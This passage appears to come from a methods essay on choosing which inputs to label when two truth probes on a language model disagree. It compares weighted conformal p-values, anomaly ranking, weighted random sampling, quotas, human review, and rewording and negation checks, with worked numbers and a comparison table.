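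Fannjiang and colleagues use the weights for predictions about a protein, but similar weights can go into a p-value. *ConfHit* (2026) gives a weighted p-value for machine-generated designs. For one candidate, it reduces to the simple formula when every weight is 1. Suppose 999 calibration texts each have a weight of 1 and a searched text has a weight of 50, because it is 50 times as likely under the search as in ordinary writing. The searched text counts towards its own p-value, which therefore can't fall below 50/1,049, or about 0.05. A 1% threshold would never flag that text, although the guarantee would still hold.

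Researchers could instead calibrate on the texts they want to keep. They could collect 99 natural texts that split probes for known reasons, such as statements with "not", and flag only inputs that score above the tenth-highest of these. The screen would then flag at most 10% of further texts of the same kind, on average. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover kinds of new text that nobody thought to include. The three-way probe has the same limitation, because it also uses a conformal method.

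### Alternatives to discarding

Researchers could avoid choosing a threshold by ranking inputs by anomaly score and labeling the least anomalous first. But if they can label only 50 of 1,000 inputs, this screens out all but the lowest-scoring 5%, which could all be familiar statements. Ranking is less strict than discarding high-scoring inputs only if researchers later get enough labels to reach them.

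A better way to use the ranking is to draw inputs at random, give high-scoring ones a smaller chance of selection, and weight each selected input by the inverse of its chance. An input with a one-in-ten chance would count ten times as much as one certain to be selected. On average, this corrects the bias towards familiar splits, although a few heavily weighted labels can make the result noisy.

A simpler option is a quota, in which researchers might reserve ten of the 50 labels for flagged inputs. In the example, 560 of the 608 flagged inputs are artifacts, so the ten labels would cover only about 0.4 novel cases on average. The quota works much better if people first remove texts that make no clear claim. The table is based on this check keeping 95% of meaningful texts and 5% of artifacts.

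| How researchers choose the 50 inputs | Meaningful | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| At random from those the screen passes | 32.1 | 4.6 |
| 40 that the screen passes and ten that it flags | 26.5 | 4.1 |
| The same, after people check the flagged texts | 31.9 | 6.8 |
| At random after people check all 1,000, without the screen | 44.5 | 8.9 |

Under these assumptions, human readers do better than the screen. At 20 seconds per text, one person could check all 1,000 in less than six hours, which may cost less than a few trusted labels. The screen would be more useful for batches too large to read, or for artifacts that look like normal sentences. If the reader caught only half the artifacts, the result would be about 22 meaningful labels and 4.5 novel ones, which is worse overall than with the screen.

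The readers need to recognise whether a statement makes a claim, but not whether the claim is true. A correct statement in advanced mathematics may look like nonsense to someone outside the field, so a general reader could reject the same novel cases as the screen. Having specialists check the doubtful cases would help, at some extra cost.

A fluent artifact can also make a clear claim and split the probes for an unrelated reason, such as an odd combination of tokens. Researchers could test for this by rewording the statement several times and checking whether the probes still disagree in the same direction. Suppose the split has an 80% chance of persisting in each rewording of a meaningful statement and a 20% chance for an artifact. Keeping inputs whose split persists in at least three of five rewordings would retain about 94% of meaningful statements and 6% of artifacts, if the outcomes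 were independent. The test needs no trusted labels, and a statement doesn't fail it just for being unlike the reference set.

The actual rates could be much less favorable. Rewording can weaken the truth signal the probes read, so some meaningful splits would disappear. A language model asked to reword a surprising claim might also turn it into a more familiar one, so someone should check that the meaning is unchanged. And if a single word, such as the name of a drug, causes the split, that word will probably appear in every version.

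Negating the statement helps with that last problem. If probe A classifies the original as true and probe B classifies it as false, both classifications should flip when the statement is negated. A probe that responds only to the drug's name would classify both versions the same way. Some probes fail on negated sentences even when they track truth on affirmative ones, so a classification that doesn't flip is a reason to examine the probe as well as the input.
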